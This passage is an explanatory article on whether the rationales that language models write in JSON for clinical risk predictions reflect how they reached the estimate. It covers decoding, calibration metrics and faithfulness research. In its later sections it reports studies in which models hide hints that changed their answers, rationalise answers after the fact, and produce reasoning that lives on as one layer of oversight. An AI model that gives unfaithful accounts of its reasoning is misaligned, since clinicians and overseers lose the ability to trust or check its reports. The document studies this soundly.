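# Structured JSON reasoning in clinical prediction: does a language model's stated reasoning reflect how it reached its risk estimate?

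## How a model produces a JSON rationale and a risk estimate

A clinical risk prediction estimates how likely a patient is to have an event, such as sepsis or death in hospital, within a stated period. Clinicians use these estimates to decide who needs closer monitoring, another test or earlier treatment. For decades the estimates came from scoring charts and statistical models, which return a number without a written explanation. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can return both a number and a written rationale that reads much like a clinician's note. Developers often ask for the two together in JSON, a plain-text format with named fields that other software can read.

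Readers will tend to assume that the rationale describes how the model reached its risk estimate. Whether it does is partly a question for experiments, but the way these models generate text already answers part of it.

Suppose a hospital sends a model the record of an invented patient. She is 78, has pneumonia, and came in from a nursing home. Her systolic blood pressure is 94 mmHg, her lactate is 3.1 mmol/L (above about 2 is a warning sign), and her creatinine, a marker of kidney function, has nearly doubled in a month. She is breathing on her own with an oxygen mask. The prompt asks for the chance that she will die during this admission, and the model returns:

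```json
{
  "reasoning": "She is 78 and has pneumonia. Her low blood pressure and a lactate of 3.1 suggest poor perfusion, and the rise in creatinine points to kidney injury. She does not need a ventilator. Overall the risk is moderate.",
  "probability": 0.32
}
```

The text in the reasoning field is a rationale, which is step-by-step reasoning that a model writes for the reader. This rationale leaves out the nursing home.

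### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model generates the digits of a risk estimate such as 0.32 in the same way as the rationale before them.

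Call the record and the instructions x, the rationale r and the number y. The probability that the model writes this rationale and then this number is

p(r, y | x) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

Here p(r | x) is the probability of writing the rationale given the record, and p(y | x, r) is the probability of then writing the number given both the record and the rationale. Much of the dispute over required reasoning arises because the number is conditioned on both x and r. The rationale can influence the number, since a high value may well be more likely after "poor perfusion" and "kidney injury" than after "stable overnight". But the lactate result and the mention of the nursing home are still in the prompt, and the model can base its number directly on them. At one extreme, p(y | x, r) equals p(y | x) whatever the rationale contains. At the other, the record affects the number only through what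 the rationale repeats. A single JSON object doesn't show where a model falls between these extremes. Agreement between the rationale and the number is also weak evidence that one influenced the other, since both come from the same record and would tend to agree anyway.

All this assumes the reasoning-first order, with the rationale ahead of the prediction. If the developer puts the probability field at the top, the order becomes answer-first and the factorisation changes:

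p(y, r | x) = p(y | x) · p(r | x, y)

When the JSON puts the risk estimate first, the probability of that estimate is not conditioned on the rationale. The model has already written 0.32 by the time it mentions the lactate, and the rationale can adapt to that number. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point about prompts that demand the conclusion first, which make the model commit to an answer before it has written its reasons. The request for reasons can still affect the number because it is part of the prompt, x. A prompt that demands an explanation may therefore produce a different number from one that does not, even when the model writes the explanation after the number.

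The argument holds for models that write from left to right, as most do. Diffusion language models instead fill in positions across the whole text, so the order of the text may not match the order in which the model formed its answer. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) examines this mismatch.

Developers can also get the wrong order by accident. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Structured Outputs*, the fields come out in the order of the schema, the developer's formal description of the fields. Its example puts a list of steps before the final answer. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes the same behaviour, except that required fields come before optional ones. So a developer who lists reasoning first but marks only probability as required gets the probability first.

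### Asking for JSON and enforcing it

The simplest way to get JSON is to ask for it in the prompt. The model usually complies, but now and then it drops a bracket or opens with a friendly sentence, and the program at the other end fails. To rule this out, providers offer constrained decoding, which blocks at each step every token that would break the required format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, give the rule, which in slightly different letters is

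p_c(w_t | w_<t) ∝ p(w_t | w_<t) · 1[w_t is valid]

where w_t is the next token, w_<t is everything before it, and the bracketed term equals 1 for a token the format allows and 0 for any other. The sign ∝ means that the software rescales the surviving probabilities until they add up to one.

Suppose the model has just written the name of the probability field. It assigns probability 0.6 to the token "0", 0.1 to the token "1", and 0.3 to a quotation mark, which would have opened the word "moderate". The schema requires a number, so the mask removes the quotation mark. The probability of "0" then rises to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, and that of "1" to about 0.14. The mask has little effect inside the reasoning string, where almost any text is valid.

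The rule checks only the next token. As Lee and colleagues point out, it does not account for whether the allowed tokens lead to a workable completion, so it does not give the same results as letting the model write freely and keeping only the valid outputs. A valid JSON object can also contain an invalid risk estimate. OpenAI supports minimum and maximum values for numbers, but Anthropic does not, so Anthropic's grammar allows a model to write 32 where the developer wanted 0.32.

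Some methods fall between the bare request and the full schema. OpenAI's older JSON mode guarantees that the output parses as JSON, but not that it has the right fields. In function calling, the model fills in the arguments of a function. A developer can force the call, and any visible reasoning then has to go inside the fields. In the experiments in *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), forced calls consisted of the arguments alone and had a median length of 328 tokens, compared with 752 when the model could first write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text generated before the answer.

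In practice, developers who enforce a format nearly always request it in the prompt too. Anthropic adds an instruction explaining the expected format when a developer switches on the constraint. Lee and colleagues excluded the combination of a constraint with no format instruction because it produced incoherent output. They instead held the prompt fixed and compared results with and without the constraint to find out where JSON reduces accuracy.

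### Thinking before the JSON begins

Many recent models are reasoning models, which generate a stretch of working before the visible reply. Users see this hidden thinking only in part, in summary or not at all. Call it h, and the factorisation gains a term:

p(h, r, y | x) = p(h | x) · p(r | x, h) · p(y | x, h, r)

If h contains the line "pressure low, lactate up, say 30 per cent", the model has more or less reached its estimate before it writes the opening bracket. It then writes the reasoning field as a second account, with h already in its context. This account may be a fair summary of h, a tidied version, or something different. The order of the fields also matters less than it would without h, because a probability at the top of the object can still depend on h, even though it comes too early to use r.

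Current commercial models work much like this. Anthropic does not apply the format constraint to thinking, so Claude can work in free prose and then answer in JSON. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, the thinking arrives in separate blocks before the reply, and developers never receive its raw text. They get either a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newest models, an empty field. Someone who receives a rationale therefore cannot directly check it against the thinking that came before it. On some of the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, developers cannot turn thinking off, although the model may skip it when a request is simple.

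Such a model might refuse to produce the JSON object above. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists a "reasoning" field in JSON output among the common triggers of a refusal, because including one can amount to asking the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the reply. It recommends requesting a short explanation, or the evidence behind a result, instead. A field named "explanation" would probably hold much the same paragraph about the woman with pneumonia, but it would no longer be labelled as the model's reasoning.

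### Three ways to get a risk

The 0.32 in the example is a stated probability, a risk that the model writes out as a number. Stated probabilities are appealing largely because any model can supply them through any interface. In *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models*, Gu, Desai and colleagues (2024) examined stated probabilities from six open models on five medical datasets. The values clustered at multiples of 10%, such as 80% or 90%. Models sometimes gave the answer they had chosen a probability below 50%.

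An answer-token probability does without the written number. The developer asks a question with fixed answers, here whether the woman will die in hospital, Yes or No, and looks up how much probability the model gave each word at the point where it answered. The model holds a raw score, or logit, for each token. With ℓ for the logit, the risk is

P(Yes) = exp(ℓ_Yes) / [exp(ℓ_Yes) + exp(ℓ_No)]

so logits of 1.2 for Yes and 2.0 for No give 3.32 / (3.32 + 7.39), or 0.31. This score is much finer-grained than tenths, and Gu and colleagues found that it separated right from wrong options better than the stated probability in all but one of their comparisons. They tested it only without a chain of thought, though. Once a model reasons first, the answer no longer sits at a predictable position and is harder to extract. They also noted that several closed models, Claude and Gemini among them, did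 not return token probabilities to developers at all.

A developer without that access can run the same prompt repeatedly and use the share of runs that predict death as the risk estimate. If three runs out of ten predict death, the estimate is 0.3. *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a study of risk prediction from intensive-care records, used ten runs per patient in one analysis. Ten runs can produce only eleven different estimates, and the estimate varies by chance. When the true share is 0.3, about 30% of ten-run batches will give an estimate of 0.1 or lower, or 0.5 or higher.

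These scores can differ widely when a rationale precedes the answer. Suppose that in 30% of runs the rationale ends with the verdict that the woman will die, and the model then answers Yes with probability 0.99. In the other 70%, it ends with the verdict that she will live, and the probability of Yes is 0.01. A developer who reads the answer token's probability after one run gets either 0.99 or 0.01. The average risk over rationales is 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.304, which repeated sampling approximates. In the notation above, sampling estimates Σ_r p(r | x) p(Yes | x, r), while the answer token gives p(Yes | x, r) for the one rationale the model wrote. Jang and colleagues describe the same mechanism in real models, where a verdict just before the answer influences the answer token.

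A more basic concern is that a next-word probability measures how likely the model is to write "Yes", not how likely the patient is to have the disease. *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2024) raises this in its subtitle. Nothing in the procedure makes the probability equal to the share of such patients who have the condition. Gao and colleagues tested two models that are now old, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, on the records of 660 hospital patients and three diagnoses. The answer-token probabilities all fell between 0.323 and 0.337, so the models gave nearly every patient the same risk.

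### Ranking patients and matching frequencies

Discrimination and calibration are two ways a risk score can be good. Discrimination is how well the predicted risks rank patients who have the event above those who do not. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match observed frequencies. For example, about three in ten patients with a predicted risk of 0.3 should have the event. Six invented patients are enough to compute the usual measures.

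| Patient | Predicted risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | died |
| B | 0.6 | survived |
| C | 0.4 | died |
| D | 0.3 | survived |
| E | 0.2 | survived |
| F | 0.1 | survived |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) compares every patient who died with every patient who survived. It equals the share of these pairs in which the patient who died had the higher estimated risk. Here, that is true of seven of the eight pairs, all except C and B, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average.

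AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, reflects how many false alarms come with each true one. A common way to compute it is to go down the list from the highest risk, note at each death the share of patients so far who have died, and average those shares. Here they are 1/1 at A and 2/3 at C, which average to 0.83. The chance level for AUPRC is the event rate, here 2/6, rather than the 0.5 of AUROC. When survivors vastly outnumber deaths, AUPRC reveals false alarms that AUROC can hide.

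Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration by grouping patients by predicted risk and averaging the gap between mean prediction and observed frequency in each group, weighted by group size. If the patients are split at a predicted risk of 0.5, A and B form the upper group, with an average prediction of 0.75 and a death rate of 0.5, a gap of 0.25. The other four have an average prediction and a death rate of 0.25, so their gap is zero. The ECE is therefore 2/6 × 0.25, or about 0.083, though different groups would give a different figure. The Brier score doesn't require groups. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, with death as 1 and survival as 0. Here it is 0.145, and lower is better. It depends on ranking as well as calibration.

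Halving every risk keeps the patients in the same order, so AUROC and AUPRC do not change, but the ECE rises to 0.125 and the Brier score to 0.178. A ward that treats any patient with a risk above 0.25 would treat patient C under the original scores but not under the halved ones. Gu and colleagues point out that such thresholds differ by intervention, low for a harmless measure and high for an invasive one, so the estimated risks have to match how often the outcome occurs.

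Conversely, risk estimates can be calibrated on average without helping a clinician choose whom to treat. If all six patients get a risk of 1/3, the ECE is zero but the AUROC is 0.5. The results of Gao and colleagues come close to this. Their mean AUROC across the diagnoses was 0.499, and the near-constant answer-token scores had an ECE of 0.07 for sepsis, which was common among their patients. For heart failure, which 11% of patients had, the ECE was 0.21 with one model and 0.25 with the other.

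### Accurate, plausible, faithful

None of these measures assesses the rationale, which can be right or wrong in three ways. It can be accurate, meaning that the lactate really was 3.1 and that a raised lactate does suggest poor perfusion. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, offer scales for this accuracy and for the quality of the inferences. They call what they score "expressed" clinical reasoning because a high score describes the text and is not evidence of the process inside the model.

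*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of the other two properties. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one correctly represents what produced the model's answer. If the nursing home raised the model's estimate of the woman's risk from 0.20 to 0.32, the rationale above is accurate and quite plausible but not fully faithful. Conversely, the rationale "I raised the risk because she came from a nursing home" might be faithful but strike a clinician as poor medicine.

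Jacovi and Goldberg argue that several tests cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful. Human judges can rate only its plausibility, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Checking whether the prediction was correct does not help either, because a wrong prediction can have a faithful explanation. Better decisions by users also do not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would perform better, although the highlights are unrelated to how the system decides. They also warn against assuming that a method is interpretable by design before someone has checked. Reasoning-first JSON invites that assumption because the reasons appear before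 the estimate, as they would if the model had used them to reach it.

They propose, however, to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary between models, tasks and individual cases. An explanation simplifies, so some mismatch with the model is certain, and a single counter-example can disqualify any method that has to be faithful everywhere.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, an audit of medical chains of thought, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) distinguish decorative from unfaithful reasoning, which discussions of faithfulness often blur. Reasoning is decorative if it did not cause the final answer, and unfaithful if it also misdescribes what did. Suppose the model based its 0.32 directly on the record, mainly the blood pressure and the lactate, without using the paragraph it wrote. The paragraph is decorative, but it names the right causes. A clinician might still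 find it useful for checking the number, as Xu and colleagues explicitly allow. If the estimate instead depended mainly on the nursing home, the same paragraph is also unfaithful.

A rationale can also affect the risk estimate without revealing what shaped the rationale. For example, the words "nursing home" might lead the model to write a gloomier paragraph, which then raises the estimate, but a reader would not learn that those words had this effect. Testing whether a rationale affects the answer therefore does not show whether it correctly names the influences on that answer. Xu and colleagues tested only for an effect on the answer, and they used multiple-choice questions. A model's confidence in its chosen letter can shift considerably without changing the letter, but a probability can show that shift.

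## The view that models should be required to write their reasoning

Many people who want models to write out their reasoning accept that the text may not reflect how the model made its estimate. They argue that on hard problems a model needs the text to reach its answer, and that a reader can check a written claim regardless of how the model produced it. They also point out that clinicians and regulators want more than a risk estimate alone.

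### Text as working memory

The practice owes much to a Google experiment reported in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The prompts put a few worked examples ahead of each question. Earlier prompts had given only the answer to each example question, and these added the steps that led to it. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, which is 6 more, and 5 + 6 = 11. Including the steps more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. On problems that needed only one step, scores rose very little or fell. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when the examples gave only answers.

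Two of their control experiments bear on JSON rationales. In one, the models gave the answer before the steps and did about as well as with no steps. Wei and colleagues reasoned that the order should not have mattered if the steps helped only by making the models recall relevant knowledge. In the other, the models wrote a row of dots before the answer, which gave them extra tokens but no way to record a result. That did not help either. On these problems, then, the steps helped only when the models wrote out their content before the answer. But the models are now very old, and each question had a single correct answer, unlike a patient's risk.

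*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why text can matter in this way. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves only up the stack, so a result from a high layer can reach a low one only if the model writes it as a token and reads it in on the next pass. A model with 80 layers can therefore carry out at most 80 layers of computation in sequence if it answers immediately. If it writes 100 tokens first, the longest possible sequence is 80 × 101, or 8,080 layers.

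Korbak and colleagues conclude that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can by default understand what it writes there. They distinguish this need from a propensity to think out loud. On an easy problem, a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, and could have answered just as well without it.

Newer evidence suggests that the text contains usable information. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026), a study of how chains of thought contribute to answers, a weaker model received part of a stronger model's chain of thought on problems it had previously failed. It solved more of them as it received more of the text, and as little as 20% of the chain made a significant difference.

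It is less clear that estimating a patient's risk is difficult in the relevant sense. For the woman with pneumonia, the model has to compare two creatinine results, infer a kidney injury, and combine that with her blood pressure and lactate. A large model could plausibly complete this short sequence in one pass. Weighing a dozen findings is a lot of work, but much of it can happen in parallel. The task might be difficult in the relevant sense for a patient with years of notes in which later entries correct earlier ones. According to *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), models often compute intermediate or even final answers in their hidden states, the internal values that users never see, and this ability grows with model size. Korbak and colleagues expected this and warned that fewer tasks would then need written reasoning.

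A JSON rationale also differs from a chain of thought. A reasoning model can use its hidden thinking as working memory, so it may not need the JSON reasoning field to reach its estimate. Korbak and colleagues mainly want to protect this hidden thinking. Developers who reward only correct final answers put no direct pressure on how it looks. When an ordinary model is prompted to write out its reasoning, that reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. The same pressure applies to a rationale written for a clinician, even if a reasoning model writes it.

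People who hold this view accept that the written reasoning is an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought "an interpretable window" on the model's behaviour, but added that nobody could yet fully characterise the computations behind an answer. Korbak and colleagues call it an incomplete representation that is useful as one safety layer among several. They also think developers could easily lose this layer, for instance by rewarding reasoning for its style or by adopting new architectures that reason without words.

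### Claims that a reader can check

If the reasoning field had given the woman's lactate as 1.3 instead of 3.1, a nurse or a few lines of code could immediately spot the mismatch with the laboratory record. With only the risk estimate of 0.32, there is nothing comparable to check, and a single death or discharge would not show whether the estimate was right. Named fields make checking easier still, because a developer can ask for a list of findings, each with its value and time, and have software compare every entry with the record.

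In arithmetic, at least, errors in the steps and errors in the answer tend to occur together. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led to correct answers and found 48 sound. Of 50 that had led to wrong answers, 54% contained major errors of understanding or coherence, and the rest had smaller faults such as a calculation error or a missing step. They had sorted the chains by outcome before reading them, which makes faults easier to find.

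Clinical inferences are harder to check than sums, so researchers have turned to expert rubrics. Jiang and colleagues propose seven domains, including factual accuracy, reasoning process and the handling of uncertainty, and describe what earns each score from 1 to 5. The rubric relies on a separate key for each case, in which clinicians list the findings, alternative diagnoses and actions that matter. On the completeness scale, a response scores 2 if it omits one critical component and the omission materially weakens the conclusion. If the key for the woman with pneumonia listed the nursing home as such a component, the model's rationale for her case would score 2 even if the rest of it were sound. A breach of a critical safety requirement is flagged separately, and high scores in other domains do not cancel the flag.

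A high score for a model's written reasoning is little evidence that its risk estimate is accurate. Jiang and colleagues note that raters can judge whether the wording of one response suits the evidence, but that assessing calibration requires predictions and outcomes for a set of cases. A model could get full marks for its reasoning and still overestimate every patient's risk by ten percentage points. Jiang and colleagues have also not yet tested whether different raters give the same scores, or whether the scores measure what they are meant to.

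Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) reviewed the existing instruments in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Most of the older ones assess trainees, and the researchers observe that these are generally based on the assumption that a person's written reasons are a meaningful account of how they reasoned. Agreement between raters varies even when they are assessing people. The original version of one tool for grading clinical notes had reliability scores of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect, and its revision reached 0.84.

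The review also describes two results that give reason for caution about relying on checklists. In ExpertLongBench, a benchmark of expert writing tasks in nine fields including medicine, models covered over two-thirds of the items on the experts' checklists, but coverage was only weakly correlated with accuracy, so a response can mention all the right things and still be wrong. In a separate test on five difficult clinical scenarios, models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the ones essential to safety, a gap that would be missed if every item counted equally.

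Checklists have the same limit as the rubric in assessing faithfulness. Jiang and colleagues recommend testing why a model gave an answer by changing the evidence or the reasoning and observing the output. Supporters of required reasoning can readily accept this, because the case for checking the written reasoning doesn't depend on it having caused the risk estimate.

### A diagnosis written as an argument

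The most developed clinical version of this idea is based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's division of an argument into parts. The data support a claim, and the warrant is the reason they support it. The backing is the general principle behind the warrant, the qualifier states how certain the claim is, and the rebuttal addresses the alternatives. For the woman in the example, the claim could be "sepsis from pneumonia", and the data could include the lactate of 3.1. The warrant would be that poor perfusion raises lactate, and the qualifier might be "medium, no blood cultures yet".

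In *From Answers to Arguments*, Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to write diagnoses as a JSON object with a field for each part. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote several candidates for each field. Language-model judges scored them, and DeepSeek-R1 merged the best into training examples. The small models then learned the format in three stages: first the facts and a ranked list of possible diagnoses, then the justification, and last the confidence level and final diagnosis.

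To test whether the confidence level was meaningful, Zhan and colleagues compared the staged model with one that had learned the same complete format in a single stage, running each model five times on each of 50 cases.

| Stated confidence | Single-stage training: outputs | Accuracy | Staged training: outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82 | 28.5% | 111 | 14.3% |
| Medium | 101 | 33.4% | 96 | 43.8% |
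| High | 67 | 35.2% | 43 | 82.2% |

Confident errors (wrong diagnoses given with high confidence) fell from 17.4% of all outputs to 3.1%. Part of the fall came from the staged model giving high confidence less often. If its 43 high-confidence diagnoses had been only as accurate as the other model's, confident errors would still have been about 11% of outputs. The rest of the fall came from its high-confidence diagnoses being right much more often. A clinician who acted only on high-confidence diagnoses would have made far fewer errors with the staged model.

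This result supports staged training, but it is weak evidence for requiring a rationale. Both models wrote all the fields, including the confidence level, so the requirement cannot explain the difference between them. The test was also small. It used a 3-billion-parameter model with an overall accuracy of 37.3%, and the five runs of each case were not independent. Neither error rate matches a whole number of outputs out of 250, so the scoring probably gave partial credit, as the paper's main accuracy measure does. The model also stated its confidence as low, medium or high, not as a probability.

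The main experiment, on 897 cases, comes closer to testing the requirement itself. A 7-billion-parameter model with no extra training scored 22.4% when it answered directly. Prompting it for ordinary reasoning first raised the score to 25.7%, and prompting it for a fuller argument raised it only slightly further, to 26.3%. After training, the advantage of reasoning over answering directly nearly vanished. A model trained on diagnoses alone scored 31.7%, compared with 30.1% for one trained on full arguments in a single stage and 32.6% for the staged version.

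The order of the fields raises a further doubt, because the ranked list of diagnoses comes second in the object, before the warrant and the backing. The model therefore writes much of its argument after giving its answer. It can still revise that answer in the final field, and the format has a set phrase for announcing a revision.

Training of this kind also conflicts with the aim of using reasoning text to understand the model. Zhan and colleagues selected training examples by how well their reasoning scored. Korbak and colleagues warn that shaping the reasoning directly may make it a less faithful account of how a model reaches its decisions. Training on rubric scores may therefore produce text that is easier to check but less informative about the model. Three clinicians blinded to the method gave the staged model the highest marks for reasoning, 71.0 against 61.0 for the runner-up, which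 shows that the text was plausible. Zhan and colleagues say that their models can still reach a correct diagnosis through flawed steps, and they suggest auditing such cases.

### What clinicians and regulators ask for

A doctor who thinks the woman's risk is nearer 10% than 32% will want to know why the model's estimate differs. The model may have counted the kidney injury twice, or used a result that the doctor missed. Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical language models, give this as the main practical reason for having models explain their reasoning. They expect transparency to build trust and eventually improve patient outcomes, but trials with clinicians have to test that prediction.

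US law gives developers another reason to supply an explanation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out the four criteria for this exemption. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that fails this criterion can still reach the market, but as a device under FDA oversight. The guidance itself is not binding, and it uses "should" only for recommendations.

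FDA staff explained the fourth criterion at a public meeting in March, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). They recommended describing the underlying sources in plain language and putting the information most relevant to the decision first, to avoid overloading the reader. They also said the agency considers how urgent the decision is, because people under time pressure over-rely on automated suggestions.

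One of their examples was software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on it, provided that only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it fails the fourth criterion. An alarm for sepsis within hours would presumably fail too, and even a good rationale would not exempt it. It is less clear whether a prediction of the woman's risk of dying during her admission would fail. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA has left open when a decision counts as time-critical, and that the guidance does not address AI.

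None of this requires the model's rationale to be faithful. The word "basis" could suggest such a requirement, since a paragraph that misstates what produced a number does not give the basis for it. But the recommended information, as the National Law Review summarises it, consists largely of inputs, methods, data sources, validation and limitations, most of which describe the software in general. A developer could supply all of it, along with the relevant facts about the patient, without testing whether the model's paragraph reflects how it reached 0.32.

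The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, instead places duties on systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it, here the hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 86 gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions. That right applies to a list of uses that includes emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general.

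The Act sets no test of faithfulness either. Article 86 calls for a meaningful explanation, so a court might read into it some requirement that the account of the system's role be true. However, the hospital has the duty to explain, and it could meet that duty by saying that staff consulted a risk score and what else they considered. Neither the American nor the European rules require step-by-step reasoning from a language model for each patient.

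### What would justify the requirement

The argument from working memory succeeds if the text affects the prediction. In the notation used earlier, p(y | x, r) must change when someone edits the rationale r but not the record x. The change should also make medical sense, so the risk should fall when a serious finding is removed from the rationale and rise when one is added. Without such an effect, the rationale holds nothing that the model used to produce its estimate.

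Checking could justify requiring rationales even if the text has no effect on the prediction, as long as bad estimates are more common among patients whose rationales fail the check. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 patients and gets 100 of them badly wrong, and reviewers reject 150 of the rationales. If errors in the rationales are unrelated to errors in the estimates, about 15 of the rejected cases will have bad estimates, the same 10% rate as among all patients. If 60 of them do, the rate is 40% among rejected cases and under 5% among the rest, and the review is well worth the time. A model that misreads a lactate value may well misstate it in the rationale and also get the risk wrong, although neither mistake caused the other. But if the model reads everything correctly and then weighs it badly, the rationale may contain no error for a reviewer to find.

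## The view that the reasoning is written around an answer already reached

Critics of required reasoning think that a model often reaches its answer first and then writes reasons to fit it. Researchers call this post-hoc reasoning. For the woman with pneumonia, the model would reach an estimate near 0.32 while processing her record, then write the paragraph about perfusion and creatinine to fit that estimate, even though the paragraph comes first in the JSON. If the critics are right, the rationale could do harm by making a clinician more confident in the number without adding evidence for it.

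Most of the research behind this view uses general questions with a fixed set of answers, although several groups have since run medical versions of the tests.

### Cues missing from the explanation

Much of this work builds on an experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 reasoning questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, using prompts biased towards a particular answer. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was (A). In another, the prompt suggested an answer. The models chose the favoured option more often, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Their chains of thought gave other reasons for the answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they did not mention the bias.

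A hint test plants a cue in the prompt and checks whether the answer follows it and whether the reasoning mentions it. The two prompts differ only in the cue, so if the answer reliably changes, the cue helped cause the change. Suppose someone adds "family say she looks much better today" to the woman's record and the estimate drops from 0.32 to 0.18. A rationale that attributes the lower risk only to her breathing without a ventilator has left out a cause. But the test can't show that the model had its answer before it wrote the rationale, since the remark might have changed the reasoning, which then lowered the estimate. The test is therefore better evidence that explanations omit causes than that they are written after the answer is reached.

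*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested whether reasoning models acknowledge hints that influence their answers. Chen and colleagues put six types of hint into multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. Training that rewarded correct answers improved disclosure a little and then stopped helping. When such training led a model to exploit hints more, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

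Both models are now old, and later ones vary widely. Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the same six types of hint on 498 questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. These rates are somewhat uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

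Young also counted keywords separately in the models' thinking and in their visible answers. Keywords acknowledging the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the thinking and about 28.6% of the visible answers. Keyword counts are crude, but the method alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The gap matters for JSON because the rationale is part of the visible answer. The nursing home could appear in a model's thinking but not in the rationale that the clinician reads.

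Whether a model reports a cue also depends on the type of cue. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Most of the cues in a patient's record that would worry a developer are helpful in this sense. For example, living in a nursing home is related to a patient's risk, so a model that uses this fact has made no error to report.

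*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) tested models with ordinary questions instead of planted hints, which a sceptic could call artificial. The researchers asked whether X was bigger than Y and, in a separate conversation, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models systematically answered Yes to both or No to both, with a coherent argument each time. A bias towards one word had apparently determined the answer, and the models changed the facts in their arguments to fit it. In the 2025 version of the paper, the rate of such rationalisation was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on. The better models rarely contradicted themselves in this way, but a model can answer both questions consistently and still have written its reasons after reaching the answer.

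### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Testing whether the written reasoning affects the answer requires changing the reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter assistant and eight multiple-choice tasks. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each, then edited the reasoning and checked whether the prediction changed.

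The simplest edit was to cut the chain of reasoning short after each sentence in turn and ask for the answer. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after four, the last three did not change it. In a second edit, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four, so the correct answer was 7.2%. The edit changed 24% to 20%, and the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options. It then chose 4.67%, so it was plainly using the written reasoning.

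On other tasks it mostly wasn't. The scores in the table summarise how often the answer changed across all the places where Lanham and colleagues cut the chain or inserted a mistake. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
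| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

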